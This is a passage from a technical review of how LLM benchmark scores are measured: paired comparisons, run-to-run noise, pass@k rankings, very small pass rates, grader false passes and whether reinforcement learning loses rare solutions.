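Comparisons change the balance, because two models usually find the same problems hard. If both models attempt the same m problems, the variance of the difference between their averages is

[Var(p_A − p_B) + (W_A + W_B)/n] / m,

where p_A and p_B are the two models' pass rates on a problem and W_A and W_B are their within-problem variances. Differences in difficulty that affect both models equally cancel out. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. An unpaired comparison, which uses only the two averages and their separate error bars, throws that advantage away.

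If pass rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5, Var(p_A − p_B) is 1/12, half its value without the correlation. (Miller's worked example gives 1/9, which is an arithmetic error.) With 198 problems and one sample per problem from each model, the smallest difference that an evaluator has an 80% chance of finding significant at the 5% level is 12.9 points. With ten samples per problem from each model, it falls to 6.8 points.

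Pairing also raises the best number of samples per problem, because it removes between-problem variance but not the variance from sampling. If a new problem takes as much of the budget as 50 samples and the evaluator draws the same number of samples from both models, n* is 10 at a correlation of 0.5 and 22 at a correlation of 0.9.

Wang measured how much noise sampling and the choice of questions each add to paired comparisons, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. In most cases, sampling added more. For models that score about 50% on HumanEval, Wang estimates that a difference must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one sample per problem. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many samples reduces it to between 2 and 4. The gain from averaging was larger for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested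 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The noise from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the noise from sampling, so averaging 36 samples per task would make it possible to detect effects about a quarter as large.

These results explain why it can be better to add problems when measuring one model's score, but to add samples when comparing two versions of that model. The results come from tests of correctness, and Wang leaves open whether they hold for other kinds of evaluation.

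Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the paired formula to published leaderboards. For each pair of models, Kotawala calculated how many questions an evaluator would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the observed one, then divided the benchmark's actual number of questions by that number. A ratio below 1 means the benchmark has too few questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large.

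One dataset covered five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, for 40 comparisons. In eleven of these, the ratio of available questions to required questions was below 1. The eleven included all seven comparisons with gaps of 2 points or less and none with a gap above 5 points. The other dataset covered the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, and compared each model with the next one down. Four of the nine comparisons had ratios below 1, and correcting for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects raised this to six. One of the added pairs had a gap of 6.6 points, which seemed to need only 432 questions before the correction but needed 13,621 after it, because the gap came mostly from a few subjects.

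Kotawala checked the method by resampling questions from three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points. At the recommended number of questions, the test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of 1,000 trials, close to the 80% target. This supports the arithmetic for gaps of that size, but it is weaker evidence for close pairs, where the observed gap is a poor guide to the true one. Kotawala acknowledges that the ratio contains no more information than the ordinary test statistic. It is a stricter standard, because a result that only just reaches significance at the 5% level has a ratio of about 0.5.

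The leaderboards give one score per question, so this analysis cannot separate sampling luck from differences between questions. More samples on the same questions might resolve some of the unresolved gaps for models whose answers vary.

### Run-to-run noise on small benchmarks

Scores on small mathematics contests can vary widely through sampling luck. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems) and MATH500, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The standard deviation from independent sampling on 30 problems is at most 9.1 points, reached when every pass rate is 0.5, so independent sampling cannot account for the 15-point figure. Their later results, from ten runs per model, stay within this limit, with a maximum of 8.9 points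 on AIME.

In those results, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Several groups had trained this model further with reinforcement learning and reported gains. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the new versions under the same conditions, most showed no significant improvement, including Open-RS1, which scored 28.9%.

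They recommend at least ten runs for benchmarks of this size. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation from 4.8 points to 1.5, so two models with similar noise must still differ by about 4 points for the difference to be statistically significant. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) used 32 samples per problem and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points between repeat evaluations on AIME 2024. Averaging 32 independent samples would reduce 4.8 points to about 0.85, so the two studies agree well.

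Running a model more times on the same 30 problems doesn't make those problems more representative. The 28.7% average and its run-to-run noise imply a standard error of about 6.7 points from the choice of problems alone. The same model scored 22.3% on AIME 2025, and the change of problems could easily account for a drop of that size. Repeated runs on one computer also don't measure differences between computers. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even after averaging over several runs.

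Scores on larger benchmarks vary less between runs, but still enough to hide typical improvements. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. According to the summary of their power analysis in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of the benchmark and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

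Current models show the same effect. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in images, repeated every evaluation three times and found a pooled standard deviation of 0.70 points. Among the models tested, GPT-6 Astra's scores varied least and Kimi K3's varied most. The scores from two single runs must differ by at least 1.93 points to count as distinguishable, and a true difference of exactly that size would meet the threshold only about half the time.

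### How many samples settle a ranking

Ranking many models is harder than comparing two, because one close pair is enough to keep the order unstable. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (*Don't Pass@k*, 2025) drew 80 samples per problem from 20 models on four contests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025. They resampled the results 100,000 times to estimate how many samples per problem it took for the ranking to match the one from all 80 and stay that way.

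Their method reports an average score with a Bayesian interval, using the same uniform prior as the interval Bowyer and colleagues recommend. The estimated pass rate on a problem with c passes in n samples is (c + 1)/(n + 2). This shifts every model's average in the same way, so the ranking is the same as with plain averages, but the interval also shows when two models are too close to rank.

For a group of 11 models, the ranking by average score settled after a mean of 44.2 samples per problem on HMMT and 27.1 on BrUMO, while the best pass@k rankings took 69.5 and 48.5 samples, respectively. On AIME 2025, the ranking by average often failed to settle within 80 samples, and with all 20 models, it did not settle on any contest. When Hariri and colleagues let models with overlapping intervals share a rank, the 20 models occupied only 11 ranks on AIME 2025 and 13 or 14 on the other contests.

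The comparison with pass@k favours the average because the target ranking is itself a ranking by average score. It shows that pass@k is an inefficient way to estimate that ranking, but pass@k may still be a good measure of what a model can do in several attempts, and ranking the models by that ability may put them in a different order.

The true ranking of real models is unknown, so Hariri and colleagues also simulated 11 models, each with a fixed pass rate on each of 30 problems. Two of the simulated models had true average pass rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 samples per problem, the method put them in the right order 83.7% of the time. It needed 199 samples per problem, or 5,970 per model, to raise that to about 95%.

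A simulation like this can show that a method recovers the truth when its assumptions hold, and how quickly. The figure of 199 applies only to the pass rates used to produce it. If the same two averages came from the distribution that Wang fitted to real benchmarks, about 120 samples would be enough, because more of the problems would have pass rates near 0 or 1 and contribute little noise. If every problem were equally hard, it would take about 240. Hariri and colleagues drew pass rates from beta distributions with a + b = 15 in another simulation, which tested whether results from an older model could speed up the ranking of a newer one. Those pass rates cluster around the model's average, so sampling noise matters far more there than in the measured benchmarks, where the ratio was between about 0.3 and 1.

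The coin simulation also holds its 30 problems fixed. If they were instead drawn from a wider population, with evenly spread pass rates and a correlation of 0.9 between the two models, the standard error of the difference would be 2.4 points even with unlimited samples. That is nearly twice the 1.3-point gap that the simulation resolves, and only more problems would reduce the standard error.

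## Experiments that drew thousands of samples per problem

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

While OpenAI was training GPT-4, it forecast the model's coding ability from smaller models that had used at most a thousandth as much compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the method. OpenAI estimated each smaller model's pass rates on HumanEval problems, averaged the logarithms of those rates, and fitted the curve

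−(average of ln p) = aC^(−b),

where C is training compute and a and b are positive constants. Schaeffer and colleagues later fitted a similar curve to Pythia models. The average becomes infinite if even one problem has a zero count. OpenAI called very low pass rates "difficult or impossible to estimate" and restricted the fit to problems that every model had solved at least once within some large sample budget. It did not publish the size of that budget.

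The restriction removes the problems that small models almost never solve, which are the ones where a large model's performance could differ most from the forecast. It also keeps some hard problems only because a small model solved them by chance, so the estimates for the weakest models are too high. These high estimates flatten the fitted curve, which tends to make the forecast for the large model too low.

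OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI hypothesised that the curve holds for every problem in HumanEval, but could check this only where smaller models had measurable pass rates.

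### Emergent abilities as a measurement effect

Forecasters had reason to worry about the problems OpenAI left out. Researchers had reported *emergent abilities*, where small models score at or near chance on a task and larger models suddenly do well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how evaluators measure performance.

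Suppose an answer is correct only if all five of its tokens are right, and the model gets each token right independently with the same probability. As that probability rises from 25% to 50% to 80%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 3% to 33%, so steady improvement on individual tokens can look like a sudden jump in accuracy. A short test exaggerates the effect because it will usually record an accuracy of 0.1% as zero.

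Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they generated more questions, every model scored above chance, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. Counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers also gave a smooth curve. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grading. On some of those tasks, the jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

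They did not claim that real jumps never happen, and other researchers think some do. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that a smooth metric can improve while the model learns nothing about the task. On a test with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% gets 0.75, half the first score, although neither model has learned to connect questions with answers. Du and colleagues conclude that some abilities appear once a model's pretraining loss, its error in predicting text, falls past a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains under continuous metrics. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their resulting definition, which ties emergence to loss rather than model size.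 The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic and transliteration, on which scores jumped sharply even with partial credit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

The argument about resolution is easier to settle than the argument about metrics because anyone can test it by collecting more data. But adding questions works only for tasks like arithmetic, where a program can generate as many as the evaluator wants.

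### PassUntil and the task scaling law

Hu and colleagues kept the same questions and drew more samples for each. They accept that coarse measurement hides small improvements, but they reject switching to smoother metrics because that doesn't explain why exact-match scores, which evaluators care about most, rise when they do. Their method, PassUntil, usually stops sampling at the first or second passing answer, so its estimates tend to be too high.

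They trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and text. Each series had seven sizes, from 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. The smallest pass rates they measured were around 1 in 100,000, which a conventional evaluation would have recorded as zero.

To forecast these rates, they derived a law from the known relationship between a model's size and its loss. Suppose that a model with N parameters gives the i-th token of the correct answer a probability of exp(−c_i·N^(−α)), which approaches 1 as the model grows. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these terms, so the exponents add up:

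PU ≈ exp(−cN^(−α)),

where PU is the pass rate that PassUntil estimates and c is the sum of the c_i. The derivation assumes that one correct answer is much more likely than any other, that a good enough model would make no errors on it, and that all its tokens improve at the same rate α. None of this is exactly true. On a chart of ln(−ln PU) against ln N, the law gives a straight line.

Under this law, steady progress can also look abrupt. If cN^(−α) is 11.5 for the smallest model and halves with each step up in size, the pass rates of the first four models are 0.001%, 0.3%, 5.6% and 24%. An evaluator who drew 100 samples from each model on one problem would probably see no correct answers from the first two.

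Hu and colleagues fitted the law to the six smaller models and forecast the pass rate of the 2.4-billion-parameter one. They did this once with one curve per benchmark and once with one per problem, then averaged the results. For problems with too few passes to fit a curve, they forecast the large model's loss on the reference answer and converted it into a pass rate, using the relationship they had found on easier problems.

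| Benchmark and training data | Measured pass rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% (9.3% too high) | 5.987% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% (21% too high) | 4.402% (2.9% too high) |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% (9.0% too high) | 0.352% (1.7% too high) |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% (8.7% too low) | 0.311% (19% too high) |

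The abstract gives only the 0.05% result, which must be partly luck. Even with HumanEval's maximum of 10,000 samples on each of its 164 problems, random variation in the measured rate would be roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of its value, so no method could reliably forecast it to within 0.05%. The other three errors are a better guide to the method's accuracy. On Emoji Movie, where the model names a film from a string of emoji, fitting each problem separately more than doubled the error.

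The forecasts also extrapolated over only a small range of compute. The 2.4-billion-parameter model used about 2.5 times as much training compute as the next smaller model, whereas OpenAI extrapolated over a factor of 1,000. The experiment does establish that pass rates far below 1% contain usable information about how a model family improves.

### Tasks that still surprised

Some tasks remained unpredictable even with finer resolution. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which the model must copy an unusual pattern from four examples. In one, the model rewrites a date with exclamation marks instead of hyphens. They used 20 questions per task and up to 100,000 samples per question.

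On three of the eight tasks, one or both of the two smallest models never passed. Each of these models failed all 100,000 samples on each of 20 questions, or two million samples in total, so by the rule of three its average pass rate on the task was below about 1.5 in a million. The curve for each of these tasks is therefore missing one or two points.

On the other five tasks, every model had a measurable success rate, but improvement sped up as the models grew, so the line on the chart bent downward. Extending a straight line from the small models would have predicted too low a score for the large one. Hu and colleagues call this *accelerated emergence*. It is harder to dismiss as a measurement effect because it remains even when no model scores zero.

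Hu and colleagues considered two explanations for the bend. One is that these tasks take several steps of reasoning. But if each step follows the law, the line bends the other way, because the step that improves most slowly ends up limiting the whole task. The other is that a model contains several internal mechanisms, or *circuits*, that can each solve the task. Small models would then depend on the circuit that works best at their size, and larger models on one that improves faster with size. A curve with two circuits fitted the data better than the straight line, though it has twice as many adjustable numbers. They describe their test of this idea as superficial.

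### Large Language Monkeys

Users can also benefit from rare successes. If a program can recognise a correct answer, a weak model that tries thousands of times may solve a problem that a strong model fails on its only attempt. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated sampling helps. They call pass@k averaged over a benchmark *coverage*.

"Large Language Monkeys" reports experiments with 10,000 samples per problem on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics), CodeContests (competitive programming) and MiniF2F-MATH (formal proofs checked by the program Lean). The experiments also included SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real bugs and requests from software projects. Each sample on that benchmark is a full agent run, so the number of samples was limited to 250 per issue to reduce the cost.

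| Model and benchmark | Coverage with one sample | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |
| All eight Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% | 0% with 10,000 |

With 250 attempts per issue, the weaker DeepSeek model solved 56% of SWE-bench Lite, while the best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. In most of the tests, coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one sample) kept rising as the number of samples grew by four orders of magnitude. It often followed a power law that depends on how many problems have very small pass rates. The 44% of issues that DeepSeek never solved may include many more such problems, because 250 failures on an issue rule out only pass rates above about 1.2% at 95% confidence.

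SWE-bench Lite, CodeContests and MiniF2F-MATH have automatic checks, so higher coverage there means more solved problems. On the two mathematics benchmarks, the researchers compared answers with an answer key that a user wouldn't have. When they selected an answer without the key, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, most of the benefit disappeared. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the selection method that improved most went only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

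A Pythia model with 160 million parameters solved more than half of a set of hard mathematics problems, but one 75 times larger solved none of the programming problems. Brown and colleagues suggest that Pythia was trained on too little code. Another possible reason is that the answer to a mathematics problem is much easier to guess than a working program.

### What false passes do to a small rate

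Let f be the probability that the grader passes a sample that is actually wrong. A sample can pass because it is right, with probability p, or because it is wrong and the grader misses the error, with probability (1 − p)f. The measured pass rate is therefore

q = p + (1 − p)f.

If f is 0.001, a true rate of 10% gives a measured rate of 10.09%, and the error is harmless. A true rate of 0.1% gives 0.2%, twice the correct value. A true rate of 0.001% gives 0.101%, and a true rate of zero gives 0.1%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 0.001% from zero, an evaluator would need about 80 million samples and would have to know f to within a small fraction of 1% of its value. In practice, evaluators can't measure a pass rate well below f by drawing more samples.

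Pass@k makes this worse, because a single passing sample is enough to count a problem as solved. With the same f of 0.001, a model that can never solve a problem has a 63% chance of at least one pass in 1,000 samples, and a pass is almost certain in 10,000. Coverage would rise smoothly towards 100% even if the model could not solve any of the problems.

False negatives do less damage than false positives. A grader that rejects 30% of correct samples lowers the measured p by 30%, which is a small shift on a logarithmic chart, and these rejections can't make an unsolved problem look solved.

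Evaluators with a small budget for checking can still have a person read every pass when passes are rare, which is also when checking is most needed. If q is 0.2%, for example, 10,000 samples produce only about 20 passes. The relevant f is then the reader's error rate.

### Guessed answers

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, compared repeated sampling with a method that doesn't use the question. For every problem, they submitted the k most common final answers in the MATH training set as guesses. The comparison used the same 128 problems and model outputs as Brown and colleagues, with k up to 1,000.

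Guessing from the list beat every Pythia model and accounted for part of the success of much stronger models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% coverage with 1,000 samples, while the list alone reached 73%. Ten samples from the model followed by 990 guesses from the list reached 91%. On factual questions, where some categories have few possible answers, guessing from the list overtook the models once k was large enough.

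This comparison doesn't prove that Pythia was guessing. The list contains k different answers, while a model's k samples often repeat answers, so even a model with some ability could score below the list. Yona and colleagues therefore read ten Pythia-12B samples with the right answer and found wrong reasoning in nine. In one of the nine, the model wrote 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5, which happened to match the key. Ten samples are few (the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share with wrong reasoning runs from 55% to almost 100%), but they are enough to doubt that Pythia-160M's 57% coverage measures mathematical ability.

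Brown and colleagues had made a similar check with a better result. They read 105 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had reached the right answer on GSM8K, three per problem, and found sound reasoning in over 90%. The share fell as problems got harder for the model, from 30 out of 30 where the pass rate was above 75% to 28 out of 30 between 25% and 75%, 27 out of 30 between 10% and 25%, and 11 out of 15 below 10%. The formula for q predicts such a decline. The hardest group covers only five problems, and its pass rates of up to 10% are still far above the rates of 1 in 1,000 or less that make 10,000 samples worthwhile.

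Three of the four bad results in that group came from one problem whose answer key was wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched the faulty key in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only GSM8K problem in the sample on which it had no matches. The smaller model matched the key at least three times, so the weaker model appeared more capable on this problem.

Hu and colleagues also had to account for lucky guesses. Their grader for Emoji Movie accepted any output that contained the film's title, and some titles, such as "It", are common words. On those questions, large and small models passed about equally often. They removed nine of the 50 films for this reason, and three of 50 date questions because the model could answer them by copying a date from the text. They also limited PassUntil to tasks where a random guess almost never succeeds. On a four-option question, f is about 25%, which is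 high enough to hide small improvements.

### Faulty tests

It is much harder to guess a program that passes its tests, but the tests can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had *flaky* tests, which can give different results for the same code. Some occasionally failed the official solution. Two of the problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a solution that didn't sort its output would pass on some runs and fail on others. A model that makes 250 attempts has more chances to pass such tests by luck. But the researchers found similar coverage when they repeated their analysis without the flaky problems, so these tests can't explain the rise from 15.9% to 56%. They would matter more when measuring the pass rate on one of those problems.

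CodeContests has the opposite fault, in that its tests reject some correct programs. Of the 122 test problems that came with Python solutions, 35 had at least one supposedly correct solution that failed the tests. Some problems allow several valid outputs but the tests accept only one, and some test inputs break the rules stated in the problem. Repeated sampling on these problems therefore succeeds partly by finding a correct program that also happens to produce the outputs the tests expect.

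### Whether reinforcement learning loses rare solutions

The largest dispute about rare passes concerns a training method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A model writes many answers to problems with known solutions, a program grades them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Developers have used this method to build models that reason at length before answering. The model before this training is called the *base model*.

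Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their reinforcement-learning-trained versions at large k, the number of attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, with 1,024 samples per problem, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training helps a model find solutions it already knows more reliably, but teaches it no new ones and causes it to lose some old ones.

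They followed one training run on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems. From the base model to the end of the run, pass@1 on 821 held-out problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%, a net loss of about 43 problems. The pattern was less consistent after shorter training with other algorithms. Three of the six they tried ended slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the same problems, and all six ended above it on MATH500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. These gaps are only a handful of problems, too few to support either side.

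One reply is that the base models were guessing. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both its chain of thought and its final answer are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every K up to 1,024. The researchers also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that rewarding only final answers still favours correct reasoning if correct reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to end in the right answer.

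The judge also passes some samples it should reject. Suppose 1% of a model's samples reach the right answer through bad reasoning and the judge approves 5% of those. Then f is 0.0005, and a model with no ability to solve the problem would still have a 40% chance of at least one pass in 1,024 samples. These false passes probably favour the base model, whose reasoning is sloppier, so they can't easily explain why the trained model won. The opposite error, rejecting sound but untidy reasoning, could explain it.

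Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading the correct answers to problems with pass rates below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed the 12 problems, out of 30, that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Of the hard problems that the base model still solved, five out of six had at least one sound solution, not counting one ambiguous case. For the trained model it was four out of six. They saw the same reversal on programming benchmarks, where lucky guesses are unlikely. So guessing inflates the base models' scores in mathematics, but it does not seem to explain the whole reversal.

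Another reply is that training does add new solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them during training. Some became solvable, but as training went on, the model stopped solving other problems, which offset more and more of these gains. Failing all 256 attempts is weak evidence that a problem was out of reach. A base model with a pass rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of failing every attempt, and then a 40% chance of succeeding at least once if the test is repeated without any training. A second experiment avoids this weakness by comparing pass@256 on whole benchmarks. A model trained only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed scored higher than the base model on difficult benchmarks.

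### Which crossovers are real

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tests whether the crossing curves in these papers could be noise. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so they rise and fall together. Separate error bars at each k therefore can't establish that two curves cross. Yang counted a crossing as real only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some small k and significantly behind at some larger one, using a confidence band that covers the whole curve at once.

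Yang tested nine public models at the usual limits on answer length. Only one met this standard, narrowly, and none did after a correction for testing nine models. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence, though Yang tested them on a different set of 1,000 problems. A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the curves never cross, but the visual impression of a crossing was much weaker evidence than both sides had assumed.

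The limit on answer length affected whether the base and trained models' curves crossed. Base models tend to write longer answers, and an answer that runs out of tokens counts as a failure. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, an 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers and 12.2% of the trained model's, and the curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens they crossed, but not significantly. At 32,000 tokens, the limit cut off 5.6% and 0.4% of answers, respectively, and the crossing was significant. A pass rate near zero can therefore mean that the evaluator stopped the model too early.

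Yang then built a cleaner test with 1,060 competition problems, a 32,000-token limit and 128 samples per problem. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at between about 10 and 60 attempts. One was ProRL, whose developers had argued that longer training keeps the trained model ahead. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no significant loss.

The test with the most samples per problem used 3,000 new problems and measured pass@k directly up to k = 4,096, which takes more than 12 million samples per model. Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways. All four versions trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, so an evaluator who stopped at 100 attempts would have missed the reversal. A version that learned by imitating worked solutions stayed ahead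 of the base model throughout.

The losses were concentrated in a few problems. The base model for ProRL solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 samples. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 samples and the other in none. Splitting the samples into halves gave similar counts (53 and 52 passes out of 64 for the first problem, none in either half for the second), so sampling luck can't explain the difference. Across the models, training improved results on most hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Over 99% of these answers ended normally, so neither truncation nor formatting caused the errors.

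A small group of lost problems is enough to reverse the ranking of the base and trained models at large k. If training lowers the pass rate on a problem from 1% to 0.01%, the average score hardly changes, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts drops from 92% to 2.5%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that developers report which problems the base model solved and the trained model lost, as well as the final score.

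*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) presents a theorem that would explain how both sets of results could be right for the models and problems tested. Under its assumptions, the curves must cross if training reduces success on a finely spread tail of hard problems, but need not cross otherwise. All the models in these direct comparisons had 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't show what happens in the far larger training runs of frontier developers.

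These experiments also cannot show that a base model is unable to solve a problem. Zero successes in 1,024 samples is consistent with a pass rate of up to 0.3%, and zero in 4,096 with a rate of up to 0.07%. The counts also depend on the sampling settings. Both Yue and Yang used *top-p* sampling at 0.95, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability and discards the rest. If every correct solution needs a discarded token somewhere, the pass rate at these settings is zero, and even a million failures would not show how often the model succeeds without the cutoff.

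## Setting the number of samples by a model's training compute

Small models pass less often than large ones, so detecting their pass rates takes more samples. Their samples also take less compute to generate. Both are reasons to draw the most samples from the weakest models in a family, and Schaeffer and colleagues wrote a formula for this in their study of Pythia.

The researchers tested checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, which span about five orders of magnitude of training compute. They gave each checkpoint 128 problems from GSM8K and, in a later version of the paper, 128 from MATH. They wanted to find pass@k for k up to 10,000, and to learn whether a curve fitted to checkpoints trained with less compute could predict the results of the one trained with the most, Pythia-12B after 300 billion tokens.

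### The compute rule

In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, the target number of samples per problem depends on the checkpoint's training compute, C:

n = 10²⁵ / C, but at least 32,000 and at most 1,000,000.

Schaeffer and colleagues write the fraction as 100 · 10^(23 − log₁₀ C), which equals 10²⁵ / C. A checkpoint trained with 10²⁰ operations gets 100,000 samples per problem. The maximum applies below 10¹⁹ operations and the minimum above about 3 × 10²⁰. They call the rule a loose heuristic and justify it by noting that pass rates tend to rise with compute. They set the minimum at 32,000 to keep it above their largest k.

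The rule also has a convenient effect on spending. An answer of T tokens takes 2NT operations to generate, and C is about 6ND, so sampling one problem takes

(10²⁵ / 6ND) × 2NT = 10²⁵ · T / (3D) operations.

The number of parameters, N, cancels, so between its limits the rule uses the same amount of compute on a small model as on a large one, provided that both trained on the same number of tokens, D, and produce answers of the same length. The amount does change over a training run, because a checkpoint saved a tenth of the way through gets ten times as many samples as the final one, and each sample takes the same compute.

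The limits matter more than the formula for the Pythia models. The table applies the rule to each model after 300 billion training tokens, using the times that Schaeffer and colleagues measured for GSM8K on an Nvidia A100 chip.

| Parameters | 10²⁵ / C | Samples per problem under the rule | GPU-seconds per 128 samples | GPU-hours per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 397,000 | 397,000 | 4 | 3.4 |
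| 70 million | 79,400 | 79,400 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 160 million | 34,700 | 34,700 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 410 million | 13,600 | 32,000 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 1 billion | 5,560 | 32,000 | 9 | 0.6 |
| 1.4 billion | 3,970 | 32,000 | 11 | 0.8 |
| 2.8 billion | 1,980 | 32,000 | 13 | 0.9 |
| 6.9 billion | 805 | 32,000 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 12 billion | 463 | 32,000 | 36 | 2.5 |

By the end of training, only the three smallest models get more than the minimum number of samples. Without this minimum, Pythia-12B would get 463 samples per problem, far too few to measure pass@10,000 directly.

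Equal compute doesn't mean equal GPU time. Pythia-12B has 857 times as many parameters as the smallest model but takes only nine times as long to generate 128 answers, probably because a tiny model leaves most of the chip idle. Without the minimum, the rule would use about 95 times as much GPU time on the smallest model as on the largest.

C also doesn't determine how much compute a sample takes. Pythia-160M after 300 billion training tokens and Pythia-12B after 4 billion have both used about 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so the rule gives each of them about 35,000 samples per problem, but each sample from the larger model takes 75 times as much compute.

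### The stopping rule that replaced it

In the later version of the paper, each checkpoint made at least 2¹⁴ (16,384) attempts at a problem, then continued until it had 10 passes or had made 2¹⁵ (32,768) attempts. This rule doesn't use C. It is a capped form of Haldane's inverse sampling, with a minimum added to keep n above 10,000. When the tenth pass ends the sampling, Haldane's correction lowers the estimated pass rate by about 10%.

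Unlike the compute rule, the stopping rule adjusts the number of samples for each problem separately. It takes more samples when a problem is very hard for a strong model, and stops at the minimum when a problem is easy for a weak one. But it can only double the number of samples, whereas the compute rule allowed a 31-fold range.

Lowering the maximum from a million samples to 32,768 reduces measurement resolution most for the weakest models. With a million samples, an evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing at least one pass if the pass rate is 3 in a million. With 32,768, the pass rate must be about 9 in 100,000 for the same chance. A checkpoint that passes a problem once in 100,000 attempts would average ten passes in a million samples, but it has a 72% chance of no passes in 32,768.

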